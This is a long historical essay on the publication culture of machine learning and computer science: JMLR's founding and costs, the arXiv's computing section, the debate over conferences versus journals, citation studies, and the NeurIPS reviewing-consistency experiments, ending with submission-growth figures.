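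Shai Ben-David, a board member who did not resign, raised another objection. He told Thompson that paper journals had to be selective because they had limited space, whereas the editors of an online journal would always be tempted to accept more. JMLR's acceptance rate instead fell from 33% in 2007 to 17% in 2021, according to *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022).

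### What a free journal costs

JMLR reviews papers much as other journals do, except that its action editors make the final decisions instead of the editors-in-chief. Articles have no page limit. Authors keep the copyright, and since 2017 JMLR has published under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse an article if they credit the author. The journal charges neither authors nor readers.

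Kent Anderson, a journal publisher, was sure that somebody was paying for JMLR, most likely MIT, and told the computer scientist Yann LeCun in an online argument that he seemed to "believe in fairies". Stuart Shieber replied in *An efficient journal* (2012) by listing the journal's costs. The largest was a tax accountant. MIT provided a few hours a year of an assistant's time and the web server, which would have cost tens of dollars a month elsewhere. Kaelbling paid for the domain name herself. The editors worked unpaid, and a student ran the website. Authors typeset their own articles using the journal's template, and few articles were copyedited.

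Shieber put the total cost at under $10,000 for the almost 1,000 articles published since 2000, or about $10 each. Kaelbling then corrected the donations figure she had given him from $7,000 to $3,500, and he lowered his estimate to $6.50 per article. He compared the cost with scholarly publishers' average revenue of roughly $5,000 per article.

Shieber owns the small company that took over JMLR's print edition from MIT Press, so he is not a neutral source, as he says himself. The main weakness of his figure, however, is that it leaves out nearly all the labour. Sever's estimate of thousands of dollars for rigorous journal review is mostly for staff time, which JMLR also needs. In 2021 JMLR had 133 action editors and 1,938 active reviewers, but its only paid worker was a part-time editorial assistant. The universities and companies that employed the others were in effect paying for the journal.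 Such employers also pay for much of the reviewing at commercial journals, so JMLR still showed how little the publisher's share of the work needs to cost when authors can typeset their own papers and editors can write their own software. Shieber doubted that every field could do this.

JMLR was run in spare time, and its company lost its tax-exempt status for failing to file paperwork. Anderson discovered the lapse, and Kaelbling admitted that she had lost track of the forms and was applying to have the status restored. The journal continued as before.

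JMLR's founders wanted a paper edition partly to reassure authors who feared that an online journal would not look serious, but print mattered less than they expected. MIT Press lost money on the edition and stopped printing it after 2004. Shieber's company cut the price from just under 30 cents a page to 8 cents, compared with about 80 cents for *Machine Learning* in 2001. JMLR gave up print in 2021. That year its departing co-editor, Schölkopf (2021), wondered in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf* whether any of his readers had ever held a volume.

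### CoRR and posting first

While the editors argued with Kluwer, computer scientists were already putting papers on personal and departmental web pages. Readers had no single place to search, and a paper could disappear when a project ended. In 1997 ACM formed a committee to plan a repository for the whole of computing. According to Joseph Halpern's *CoRR*, the committee considered joining the physicists' server at Los Alamos National Laboratory (now the arXiv), joining a network that linked the technical reports of more than 100 institutions, or building something new. It combined the first two. The Computing Research Repository (CoRR) opened in September 1998, using the physicists' software, and is now the arXiv's computer science section.

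Authors classified and uploaded their own papers and kept the copyright. As in physics, nobody reviewed the papers first. (In 2025 the arXiv began to require prior peer review for surveys and position papers in computing.) Authors could post corrected versions, but the earlier ones stayed online with their dates. Halpern explains that this protects a researcher who improves on someone else's preprint. If the other person then replaced the preprint with something better and the old version vanished, the researcher's improvement would look foolish.

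CoRR began slowly. After roughly its first year it held about 1,800 papers, half of them from an older archive on computation and language, and was receiving slightly less than one new paper a day. Users complained that they had to submit the source files for their typeset papers. A first submission could easily take more than 45 minutes. Halpern thought it was too early to tell whether CoRR would catch on.

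Halpern's account stops well before posting to CoRR became routine in machine learning, and neither JMLR's announcement nor the resignation letter mentions CoRR. The reasons to post are easier to establish than when most people started. Posting gave an author an early date for her result, with little risk that a journal would later refuse the paper. Some journals in medicine and chemistry refused papers that had already appeared online, but all six major computing publishers that Halpern asked allowed preprints. He suspected that such a rule was easier to enforce where one or two journals dominated a field.

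Posting also becomes more attractive as more people do it, because readers start to look there first and somebody else may claim a result while its author waits to post. Halpern predicted in *A response to the commentaries on CoRR* that once some researchers posted their papers, others would follow.

He also saw that a journal's editors could arrange peer review as usual and then publish only a list of links to the approved papers on CoRR. This resembles the seal of approval that Kaelbling had considered. JAIR agreed to post all its papers on CoRR, but JMLR remained a conventional journal with its own website.

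### A journal company that publishes proceedings

JMLR quickly became the field's leading journal. In the 2002 rankings, it came first of 74 artificial intelligence journals by impact factor, which measures how often a journal's recent articles are cited. By 2012 it was eighth of 108, and *Machine Learning* was 33rd.

JMLR did not draw the field away from conferences, and its founders did not intend it to. The resignation letter doesn't mention conferences. Free access made JMLR better than *Machine Learning*, but JMLR still lacked a conference's audience and fixed decision date. Its reviewing also became much slower. In 2021 the median wait for a first set of reviews was 187 days, compared with the six weeks promised in 2000. That is longer than NeurIPS now takes to reach a final decision. The delay is partly due to JMLR's reliance on volunteers. Submissions per action editor rose from 4.5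 in 2010 to 11.7 in 2020.

Conference organisers also had trouble with commercial publishers. In 2006 Neil Lawrence and two colleagues held a workshop at Bletchley Park on Gaussian processes, a statistical method for learning functions from data, and wanted to publish a short proceedings. They asked Springer, which publishes many such volumes in its *Lecture Notes in Computer Science* series. Lawrence (2015), in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, recalls a dismissive reply and a prohibitive price. He asked JMLR whether it had considered publishing proceedings.

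Some at JMLR were sceptical until Geoffrey Hinton suggested something similar. He proposed the name *Transactions in Machine Learning Research*, which JMLR's organisation later adapted for a new journal, TMLR. The proceedings series started in early 2007 as *JMLR: Workshop and Conference Proceedings* and took the name *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR) in 2015. Like JMLR, PMLR publishes online and leaves copyright with the authors.

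The first volume came from Lawrence's workshop. The second, PMLR's *Proceedings of the Eleventh International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (2007), contained the papers of a full conference. Marina Meila, one of its two editors, had signed the resignation letter less than six years earlier.

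## The dispute over whether computer science should return to journals, 2009 to 2025

By 2009 a computer scientist could post a result on the arXiv and have it available to readers within a day, and JMLR had shown that a journal could be free to read and cheap to run. Conferences had therefore lost much of their advantage in speed and access. That May Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, asked whether conferences should still be the main place to publish. In August the theorist Lance Fortnow argued that they should not. The debate continued for more than a decade, mostly in the same magazine and on blogs, but computer scientists hardly changed how they published.

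### Vardi's letter and Fortnow's article

In *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*, Vardi (2009) wrote that, as far as he knew, no other science published mainly at conferences. He feared that computer scientists were like the drunk driver in a joke who hears on the radio that a car is on the wrong side of the highway and thinks that all the other cars are.

His main worry was peer review. He wrote in his letter that program committees worked under so much pressure that their reviews fell short of careful refereeing, and that people called conferences "refereed" mostly to satisfy tenure committees. Journal referees were supposed to do the careful checking later, but authors turned only a small fraction of conference papers into journal articles. He also didn't think conferences were especially fast any more, since physicists posted preprints and *Science* typically reached a decision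 in two months, sooner than a computing conference did.

Vardi gave no figures on the quality of reviews, and readers of a blog that reprinted parts of the letter reported very different experiences. Several said that selective conferences had reviewed their papers as thoroughly as any journal. An anonymous theorist disagreed strongly, saying that reviewers at FOCS and STOC, the two leading theory conferences, had no time to check long proofs, so committees relied on the author's reputation and on whether the argument sounded plausible. The theorist knew of half a dozen seriously mistaken papers that their authors still listed on their CVs. FOCS and STOC did not publish corrections, since authors were expected to make them in the journal version. One anonymous comment can't establish how common such errors were, but if an author never writes a journal version, nobody is responsible for correcting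 the paper.

Fortnow (2009) argued in *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up* that rating papers and researchers had crowded out the other three purposes of conferences: spreading new results, letting people network and recruit, and discussing controversial issues. He was more concerned about this than about errors.

He explained this by the growth of the field. In the 1980s the major conferences began to receive more good papers than they could accept. They stayed small and became more selective, and researchers founded specialised conferences for the papers that no longer fitted. By 2009 there were about a dozen theory conferences in the United States alone. Few people had the time or money to attend a conference where they weren't presenting, so most meetings drew hardly anyone without an accepted paper. A researcher could go to several conferences a year and still miss most of the field.

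Fortnow also thought that committees tended to choose the wrong papers. They usually recognised the best and worst submissions, but most were solid work in between, and there was room for only some of it. Few committee members knew enough to judge a specialised result, and those who did often knew its authors. Members preferred papers in their own areas and settled the hardest cases by consensus, which favoured safe, technical papers over those that proposed new models or directions. Authors submitted when a deadline arrived rather than when the research was ready, and many did just enough to get a paper accepted.

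As evidence, he wrote that the top theory conferences had initially rejected, or never published, nearly half of the papers that went on to win the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science. He gave no source, and the first reader to comment on his blog asked how he knew about the rejections. The prize went only to papers that had appeared in journals, so his figure leaves out excellent work that appeared only in conference proceedings. Some authors may never have submitted their papers to a top conference. The figure suggests that conference committees miss important work, but it can't show that journals miss less, because nobody had counted how many of the winners a journal had first rejected.

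Fortnow wanted archives such as the arXiv to spread results, journals to establish reputations and conferences to bring people together. He asked the leaders of major conferences to move first by holding them less often and accepting every reasonable paper for presentation, without publishing proceedings. He wanted ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to let their specialist groups reorganise or close conferences, even at a financial loss. He also asked the Computing Research Association to replace its 1999 memo, which had ranked conferences above journals, with a statement in favour of journals. The association probably seemed receptive, since Dan Reed, its board chair, had called in March 2009 for restoring journals to "their rightful place as the lasting archives of scientific knowledge".

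One reader objected that researchers who struggled to pay for conferences when their careers depended on it would hardly pay to socialise. But the conferences Fortnow proposed would have accepted far more talks, so more people could have claimed travel money, as they do for the large neuroscience meeting that Grudin described. A graduate student on the same blog supported Fortnow. The student paid for most of their own travel and chose where to submit partly based on travel costs, whereas submitting to a journal cost nothing.

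Fortnow's argument, like his title, was about maturity. Conference publishing had suited a young discipline, he argued, but computer science was now more than half a century old and every major university needed a department. He assumed that a mature field publishes in journals. By his own account, though, computer science had matured without doing so, which makes the lack of a journal culture a poor sign of a field's age or quality.

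### Overloaded committees

*Program Committee Overload in Systems* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) appeared in the same issue of *Communications* as Vardi's letter. The two researchers worked in computer systems, the branch of the field that builds operating systems and networks, and reported that its leading conferences were struggling to review all their submissions. The number of good conferences could not grow to match, because people can attend only so many.

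Committees responded by growing larger or by having each member read fewer papers, which made the work less attractive. Senior researchers often said they served for the broad discussions about where the field was going, which are hard to have when only two or three people in the room have read a given paper. Birman and Schneider feared "a sort of death spiral" in which senior researchers stayed away and younger ones then had less reason to serve because they lost the chance to meet them.

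They blamed part of the overload on changes that had made conferences fairer. Two leading systems conferences had once shown authors' names to the whole committee, so anyone who submitted immature work risked embarrassment in front of the most important people in the field. Rejected authors got only a few hurried sentences of feedback. Later the conferences hid the names and sent everyone detailed reviews. Rejection now did authors little harm and helped them improve their papers, so they submitted rough drafts, revised them and tried again until a committee accepted them. Overloaded reviewers looked for flaws that would let them reject a paper quickly, which hurt ambitious papers with fixable problems more than modest, polished ones.

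Birman and Schneider proposed that committees stop writing detailed reviews for the bottom two thirds of submissions. That would discourage premature papers, though it would be hardest on newcomers without experienced colleagues to ask for comments. They also wanted more work to go to journals, where a large project did not have to be split into twelve-page papers. They gave no submission counts and limited their claims to systems research, but reviewers in machine learning later had similar complaints.

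### Who makes journals slow

Vardi wrote in 2010 that most of the reaction to his letter and Fortnow's article had been sympathetic. One correspondent wanted to abolish conference proceedings. Jano van Hemert, in a letter to *Communications* in November 2009, replied that computing's journals would first have to improve, because most took at least a year to accept or reject a paper, while editors in other fields decided in weeks or sometimes days.

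Vardi (2010), in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*, agreed that the journals were slow, although he had seen anecdotes but no data. Part of the delay came after acceptance, because editors kept a backlog of articles to avoid an empty issue. At successful journals the backlog could reach two years. *Communications* had cut its backlog to six months by publishing some articles only online, and other journals could do the same.

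Vardi blamed computer scientists themselves for the wait before a decision, since they were the editors and referees. They reviewed conference papers on time because conferences had deadlines and mattered to careers, but they put off journal papers because they cared less about journals. For example, an anonymous reader of Fortnow's blog post *Vardi: Are Conferences Worth Fixing?* (2009) ignored every request to referee for a journal, on the grounds that nobody read journals and referees got no credit.

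If Vardi was right, faster journals alone would not have changed authors' habits, and there was already a little evidence of this. Birman and Schneider reported that systems researchers were still reluctant to submit to ACM's journal on computer systems after it reduced its reviewing delays. This is only one case, but it suggests that slowness was a result of low prestige as well as a cause of it.

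The comparison with *Science* was also somewhat unfair. One of Fortnow's readers pointed out that computer science journal papers often ran to thirty or fifty pages. Another thought that mathematical papers took at least ten times as much work to referee as experimental ones, and saved them for the summer and winter breaks. Theory journals could probably have been quicker, but perhaps not as quick as *Science*.

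Machine learning had a further obstacle, according to a reader of Fortnow's earlier post who had heard about it from colleagues in the field. Journals in the field asked for 30% new material in any article based on a conference paper, and they did not count proofs omitted from the conference version for lack of space. An author with enough new results for a journal nearly had enough for another conference paper, which more people would notice. Theorists, by contrast, could usually just add the missing proofs. The report is secondhand, but it fits Grudin's account of how rules against republication discouraged journal versions.

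### Journals as certifiers

Joseph Halpern and David Parkes, who wrote the 2011 Communications of the ACM piece on journals for certification, expected all papers to be on public archives soon. Halpern ran CoRR, the computing section of the arXiv. It had grown by 35% to 40% a year for several years, and he anticipated more than 7,000 new papers in 2011. Individual papers are harder to notice in a larger archive, so certification becomes more valuable as distribution gets easier.

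Halpern and Parkes thought journals could certify papers better than conferences because they had no deadlines, could allow more pages and could check a revised version. By a journal they meant only an editor and a board whose judgement the community accepted, and JAIR had already shown that such a group did not need a publisher. They rejected citation counts as a substitute because citation rates vary between fields and with fashion, and because an economist can't tell from a count whether a computer scientist's paper on game theory matters to economics. They didn't expect much from open online comments either, since the people whose opinions readers most want are usually busy.

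Journals would have to become much faster, and Halpern and Parkes suggested some practical ways to do this. As editor of the *Journal of the ACM*, Halpern had offered to pass a rejected paper's reviews to the next journal so that its editors did not have to start again. Halpern and Parkes also described an economics journal whose authors either promised to review two papers, each within 21 days of receiving it, or paid $350 to submit. A late review cost them $200. Such a rule would give journal referees the deadlines that Vardi thought they lacked, but Halpern and Parkes offered no evidence on how well it had worked at the economics journal.

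Other computer scientists wanted to end the distinction between journals and conferences. Wallach (2011), in *Rebooting the CS Publication Process*, imagined a single archive for the whole field, in which a journal or conference would add a label to a paper already there. An author could attach old reviews to a resubmitted paper and explain what she had changed. Yann LeCun favoured a "free-market" version, which Arora (2013) described in *Thoughts on Paper Publishing in the Digital Age*. Independent groups of reviewers would publish their opinions of arXiv papers, with or without the authors' permission. Wallach admitted that the hardest part would be getting any professional society to begin, and that societies would lose income from subscriptions.

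### Barak's defence of conferences

Barak (2016), in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, agreed with many of the complaints but thought most applied to any system of peer review. He had worked for both journals and conferences, as an editor of the *Journal of the ACM* and as program chair of FOCS.

Barak spent much of his time at the journal looking for referees, one paper at a time, whereas a conference recruits its reviewers before the papers arrive. He estimated that at the journal's pace he would have needed decades to get through the papers he handled in six months at FOCS. He also doubted that moving everyone to journals would make reviews more careful, because the same people would have the same number of hours for reviewing.

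He thought a talk conveyed the main ideas of a theory paper better than the paper did, and that computer scientists gave better talks than people in journal-based fields because more depended on their talks. This is a good reason to hold conferences but a weaker one to let them certify papers, since the conferences Fortnow proposed would also have had talks, and more of them.

Barak disagreed most strongly with Fortnow over who should select papers. Fortnow complained that senior scientists were too busy for committees and left decisions to people with less experience. Barak welcomed the younger members, who often knew the newest research best. A journal's board changes slowly, and if its members dislike a kind of work they can keep it out for years, whereas a conference committee has different members each year. He added that inexperienced reviewers do better when they can compare a batch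 of papers than when they judge a single one. These arguments don't address Fortnow's point that committees prefer safe papers, because changing the members each year helps with individual biases but not with a bias that comes from how every committee reaches consensus.

Barak accepted that conferences and journals are good at different things. He used "reviewing" to mean a panel picking out the work of widest interest, and "refereeing" to mean someone checking a paper for correctness and helping the author improve it. Reviewing is suited to many short opinions, while refereeing needs a few deep ones. He liked the idea of a journal automatically taking papers from certain conferences and going straight to revision. Its referees would not have to judge importance again. They could be students, and some could give up anonymity and receive credit in print.

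### What the citation studies measured

During this dispute, several groups compared how often researchers cited conference papers and journal articles. Freyne, Coyle and colleagues (2010), in *Relative Status of Journal and Conference Publications in Computer Science*, concentrated on artificial intelligence and machine learning. In 2008, they collected Google Scholar citations for 3,258 papers from 15 conference series and 5,506 articles from 15 journals, all published around 2000 to 2003. To check the method, they compared their journal scores with the standard impact factors and found a correlation of 0.86.

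The leading conferences did about as well as middle-ranking journals and better than journals in the bottom half of the standard ranking. The best journals did better than the conferences, with *Machine Learning* and the *Journal of the ACM* scoring 30 or more, compared with 20 for the top conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. So in the years just after the editors of *Machine Learning* resigned, the most cited work in the area was still appearing in journals. Some of those articles probably expanded on conference papers, which would have given them a head start in citations.

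Chen and Konstan's *Conference Paper Selectivity and Impact* (2010) covered computing more broadly. It used ACM's digital library to compare 14,017 full papers from 600 conferences with 10,277 journal articles, all published between 1970 and 2005. Over the two years after publication, conference papers averaged 2.15 citations by other authors and journal articles averaged 1.53. Over four years the order reversed, with journal articles averaging 4.03 and conference papers 3.16. Journal articles seem to gather citations more slowly, so a two-year count favours conferences.

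Citation rates also varied widely among conferences. Papers from conferences that accepted less than 20% of submissions averaged about 3.5 citations in two years. Papers from those that accepted more than 55% averaged less than half a citation, and three quarters had none. Journal papers were cited about as often as papers from conferences with acceptance rates near 30%.

Selective conferences could earn more citations because their committees filter out weak papers, or because their reputation attracts better submissions and more readers. Chen and Konstan called the second explanation signalling. To separate the two, they kept only each conference's most cited papers, up to a tenth of the number submitted, so a conference that accepted 90 of 300 submissions would keep its top 30. If stricter filtering were the whole explanation, these top papers should have been cited about equally at every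 conference. Those from selective conferences were still cited more, so signalling played some part.

Chen and Konstan suggested that an acceptance rate of 15% to 20% would bring a conference the most citations. In *Conference Acceptance Rates*, Fortnow (2010) disliked this advice, partly because it treated conferences as journals. He explained the pattern more simply, arguing that authors submit to a prestigious conference even when their chances are poor, which lowers its acceptance rate. If so, an obscure conference would not become prestigious by rejecting more papers.

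Freyne and colleagues were much more critical of acceptance rates, calling their link with citations weak at best, though the two groups had found nearly the same thing. In both datasets, selectivity accounted for between 25% and 30% of the variation in citations between conferences. For instance, ICML and its European counterpart were similarly selective, but ICML papers got twice as many citations.

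Vrettas and Sanderson (2015), in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, criticised Chen and Konstan for comparing the most selective conferences with all journals, regardless of quality. Their own, much larger sample had 195,513 papers from 630 conferences and 108,600 from 290 journals, all published between 2007 and 2011. They sorted the conferences and journals by quality grades that Australian experts had assigned. The table gives the average citations for papers of at least five pages.

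| Grade | Journals | Conferences | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* (elite) | 7.0 | 9.5 | Conferences |
| A | 4.8 | 4.8 | Neither |
| B | 3.5 | 2.7 | Journals |
| C | 2.6 | 1.8 | Journals |
| All | 4.5 | 4.7 | Little difference |

Only 45 of the 630 conferences were in the elite group, and citation rates varied widely among them. Two thirds of the conference papers were from conferences graded B or C, and journals of the same grade had higher citation rates. Vrettas and Sanderson concluded that computer scientists should defend only their best conferences as places to publish finished work and treat the others as meetings. This would leave the main machine learning conferences as they are, but it weakens the case for the many small ones.

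Kim (2018), in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science*, studied 517,763 authors in the dblp database who had published in both conferences and journals by 2016. About 64% had published first at a conference, 25% had published first in a journal, and the rest had started with both in the same year. On average, each author had 9.12 conference papers and 5.65 journal articles.

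Kim asked whether conference papers were early versions of journal articles. For the average author, only 29% of co-authors and 17% of title words appeared in both kinds of publication, so he concluded that conferences were a separate channel and not a first step towards a journal. He acknowledged that titles are a crude guide because authors can rename papers. But earlier studies that followed individual papers found that only a quarter to a third of conference papers became journal articles. Defenders of conferences can take this as proof that a conference paper stands on its own. It also supports Vardi's complaint that most conference papers never receive the careful refereeing that a journal version was supposed to bring.

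These studies are good evidence that computer scientists read and use work from top conferences, but none of them tested whether the papers were right. A paper can collect hundreds of citations before anyone notices a gap in its main proof, and some later citations may come from researchers pointing out the gap. If signalling is real, researchers also cite some papers partly because of where they appeared, so citations are not fully independent of the prestige they are supposed to measure. To settle Vardi's question about reviewing, someone would have had to check the proofs and rerun the experiments in samples of conference and journal papers.

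### Journals with a conference attached

Some communities outside machine learning combined journals and conferences. In computer graphics, the journal *ACM Transactions on Graphics* began to publish every technical paper from SIGGRAPH, the field's main conference. The conference committee accepts a paper conditionally, and one of the original reviewers then checks that the author has made the required changes. An author can also submit directly to the journal at any time, with looser page limits, and later present the article at SIGGRAPH.

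Database researchers made a larger change. By 2011 their VLDB conference accepted papers only through a journal, the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*. The journal took submissions all year, promised reviews within two months and allowed authors to revise. Papers accepted by a certain date got a place at the next conference. Halpern and Parkes preferred this to publishing a conference's papers as a special issue of a journal, which keeps the conference's deadline and page limit. However, the database journal also had strict page limits.

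Logic programmers chose to publish their conference papers in journal special issues. Hermenegildo (2012), in *Conferences vs. Journals in CS, what to do?*, explains that they did so mainly because of how computing looked to outsiders. Universities and funders ranked departments using databases that covered journals well and conferences badly. In a chart of publications by department at ETH Zurich, the bar for computer science was tiny. Hermenegildo had often persuaded officials to make an exception for computing, but their successors then cancelled it as an unfair privilege. He had come to think that computer scientists could win individual arguments with officials but could not settle the issue permanently.

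From 2010 the papers of the main logic programming conference appeared in the journal *Theory and Practice of Logic Programming*. Authors still met an annual deadline, and the program committee became the editors of a special issue. At least three referees reported on each paper, and the committee rejected it, accepted it or asked for a revision. Authors who revised explained how they had answered the criticisms, and usually the same referees read the new version. If a paper was promising but still not ready, the committee could recommend it to the journal for further review outside the conference. The process fitted into the usual conference timetable because there was no wait for printing.

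Birman and Schneider had complained that nobody checked whether the final version of a conference paper fixed the problems reviewers had raised. All three arrangements dealt with this, and the database journal also reduced deadline pressure. They did less for Fortnow's aims, since a researcher still needed an accepted paper to present. Hermenegildo thought this made them practical. Researchers were attached to their conferences, and he expected them to accept only a change that kept the meeting much as it was.

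### Zero impact

In *Publish and Perish* (January 2020), Vardi wrote that his columns of the past decade had been widely read and mostly well received, but had "zero impact" on how computer scientists published. He now thought he had overlooked predictability. Conferences announce in advance when authors must submit, when they will see the reviews and when they will get a decision, while most journals promise none of this. Fortnow had blamed deadlines for hasty work, but they also made people finish their papers.

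Vardi thought the predictability was partly an illusion. An author knows when a conference will decide but not how many conferences she will have to try, and each new committee may want something different. He asked all computing conferences to add a round of revision, as some had already done. He also called a computing conference "a journal that meets in a hotel" and raised a new objection to it, estimating that each participant caused about a ton of carbon dioxide emissions. He wanted conferences to let authors present by video if they would otherwise have to fly.

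Within months the pandemic had moved conferences online. In *Reboot the Computing-Research Publication Systems*, published at the end of 2020, Vardi wrote that the experience had strengthened his view that the publication system was "badly broken". He appealed to the professional societies to coordinate a change, because everyone wanted one but nobody wanted to go first, which is roughly what Bouma-Sims's account of path dependence would predict.

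Others continued to argue for journals. Mandrioli, writing in the European magazine ERCIM News, argued that evaluating research should take time and that page limits rewarded small advances over long projects. He wanted conferences to go back to circulating and discussing ideas. *Reversing the Fossilization of Computer Science Conferences*, a later post on the *Communications* blog, compared conferences to an annual qualifying exam with increasingly rigid rules about what a paper should look like.

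The Computing Research Association never made the statement that Fortnow had asked for. Its July 2025 guidance, by Amato and colleagues, again called reviewed conferences the primary place to publish. It dropped the 1999 memo's arguments about speed and the number of reviews, and relied on prestige and competition for places. Conferences have both largely because computer scientists already send them their best work. The guidance did advise universities to judge each candidate by the standards of the candidate's subfield, since customs vary so much within computing.

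## Strain on conference reviewing and the launch of TMLR, 2014 to 2026

Vardi and Fortnow had both complained about how conference committees choose papers, but neither could say how often two committees would disagree on a paper. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS) measured this by sending a tenth of their submissions to two committees. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, with more than five times as many submissions. At that year's meeting three researchers announced a new journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), partly because the conferences had grown so fast.

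### The 2014 experiment

The program chairs in 2014 were Corinna Cortes of Google Research and Neil Lawrence, who had earlier started PMLR. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and divided the area chairs by hand so that each committee had enough expertise. About 170 of the 1,678 submissions, picked at random, went through the whole review process twice, once with each committee. Authors replied to both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews.

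| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. This was not very surprising, since Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. Researchers were more alarmed that each committee had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Both figures describe the same result. Suppose each committee accepts 25% of the papers and they disagree on 26%. Because they accept equally many, half of the disagreements are papers that only the first committee accepted. Those papers are 13% of all papers, and 52% of the ones the first committee accepted. The actual shares were slightly lower (21 of 43 and 22 of 44) because the committees accepted a little more than a quarter of these papers.

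If two committees had each accepted 25% of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75, since either committee could be the one that accepts). Each would have rejected 75% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees had about 31% fewer disagreements than the lotteries would have produced. Each rejected about 82% of the papers the other rejected, which is not far above the 75% expected from a lottery.

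The sample was small, especially for accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share of accepted papers that a second committee would also have accepted was between 38% and a little over 60%.

To find out where the disagreement came from, they divided each review score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores. Shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation that remained after they removed generosity. Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of the personal opinion. A simulation with three reviewers per paper predicted that one committee would accept about 62% of the papers the other accepted. Adding more reviewers raised this figure, but by less each time.

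Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be consistent but wrong if both picked papers by the number of references. So they compared the 2014 submissions' review scores with the citations the papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

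That conclusion is a little too strong, because all the accepted papers had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores leaves little room for a correlation to appear. But the narrow range doesn't easily explain why the most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Many of the 1,264 rejected papers soon appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found 427 in other conferences and journals, including 72 at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 33 at ICML and 14 in JMLR.

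If committees are going to make mistakes, it helps if they make different ones, because an author rejected by one can try another. In *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, Barak used the NIPS result as one more reason to prefer committees whose members change. Changing the members helps only authors who have time to keep trying. A doctoral student with two papers that each have an even chance of acceptance will have both rejected a quarter of the time. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging individual researchers by counting their papers at top conferences, particularly early in a career. Companies had also begun to use such counts in performance reviews.

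### The 2021 repeat

Many researchers believed that reviewing had become more random as the conference grew. In 2021 its four program chairs duplicated 10% of the 9,122 submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair (who oversees several area chairs). The committees did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

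The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. They accepted 22.7% on average, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on 35.1%. As in 2014, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviewing had become noisier since 2014, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change.

Reviewing had not become more consistent either, although the disagreement rate was 23% rather than 26%. Authors had withdrawn 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews, and the 23% rate includes each withdrawal as an agreement. The two committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers they both decided, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses that figure for comparison.

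Area chairs and senior area chairs later saw the other committee's reviews and answered a survey about the disagreements. In 48% of the answers they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. In some more serious disagreements, one committee might have found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, the kind of mistake that worried Vardi.

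The chairs also calculated what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. The last column of the table gives the result for two lotteries.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (only those chosen for talks or "spotlights") | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (the real decisions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
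| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees agreed on the top papers hardly more than chance would predict. One chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. By contrast, raising the acceptance rate from under a quarter to a third would not have made decisions more arbitrary relative to a lottery. Making NeurIPS more selective would probably make its choices more arbitrary, which is a problem for departments that treat a low acceptance rate as a sign of quality.

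The experiment may have created some of the disagreement it measured, because in 50 cases authors replied only to the committee that had given their paper the higher scores. Authors were no more reliable as judges than the committees. In a companion survey, their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, but the actual rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time.

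Beygelzimer and colleagues advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection. They also invited the community to debate a different kind of reviewing, in which NeurIPS would check whether a paper was technically correct and leave its importance to readers. (The journal PLOS One already worked in a similar way.)

Neither experiment included a journal, so neither shows whether journals do better. Studies in other fields have also found that reviewers often disagree. A journal's referees might agree more often because they can check a revised version, but testing this would require sending the same papers to two editors.

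Huang estimated how consistent ICLR's decisions were without running an experiment, using public scores from 134,912 reviews written between 2017 and 2025. He separated each paper's quality from reviewer noise, much as Cortes and Lawrence had, and then simulated two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. For NeurIPS 2021, his method predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the experiment there had found 26.6%, so his ICLR estimates are probably too low. Authors also withdrew many more papers before a decision in later years, which makes early and late years hard to compare. His study is weak evidence of how noisy the decisions are, but it doesn't support the belief that growth has made them much noisier.

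### Twenty thousand submissions

The growth itself is not in doubt.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 414 | 1,474 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | More than 8,000 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 20,518 |
| ICLR 2017 | 489 | | |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,663 | | |
| ICML 2026 | About 24,000 | 6,352 | |

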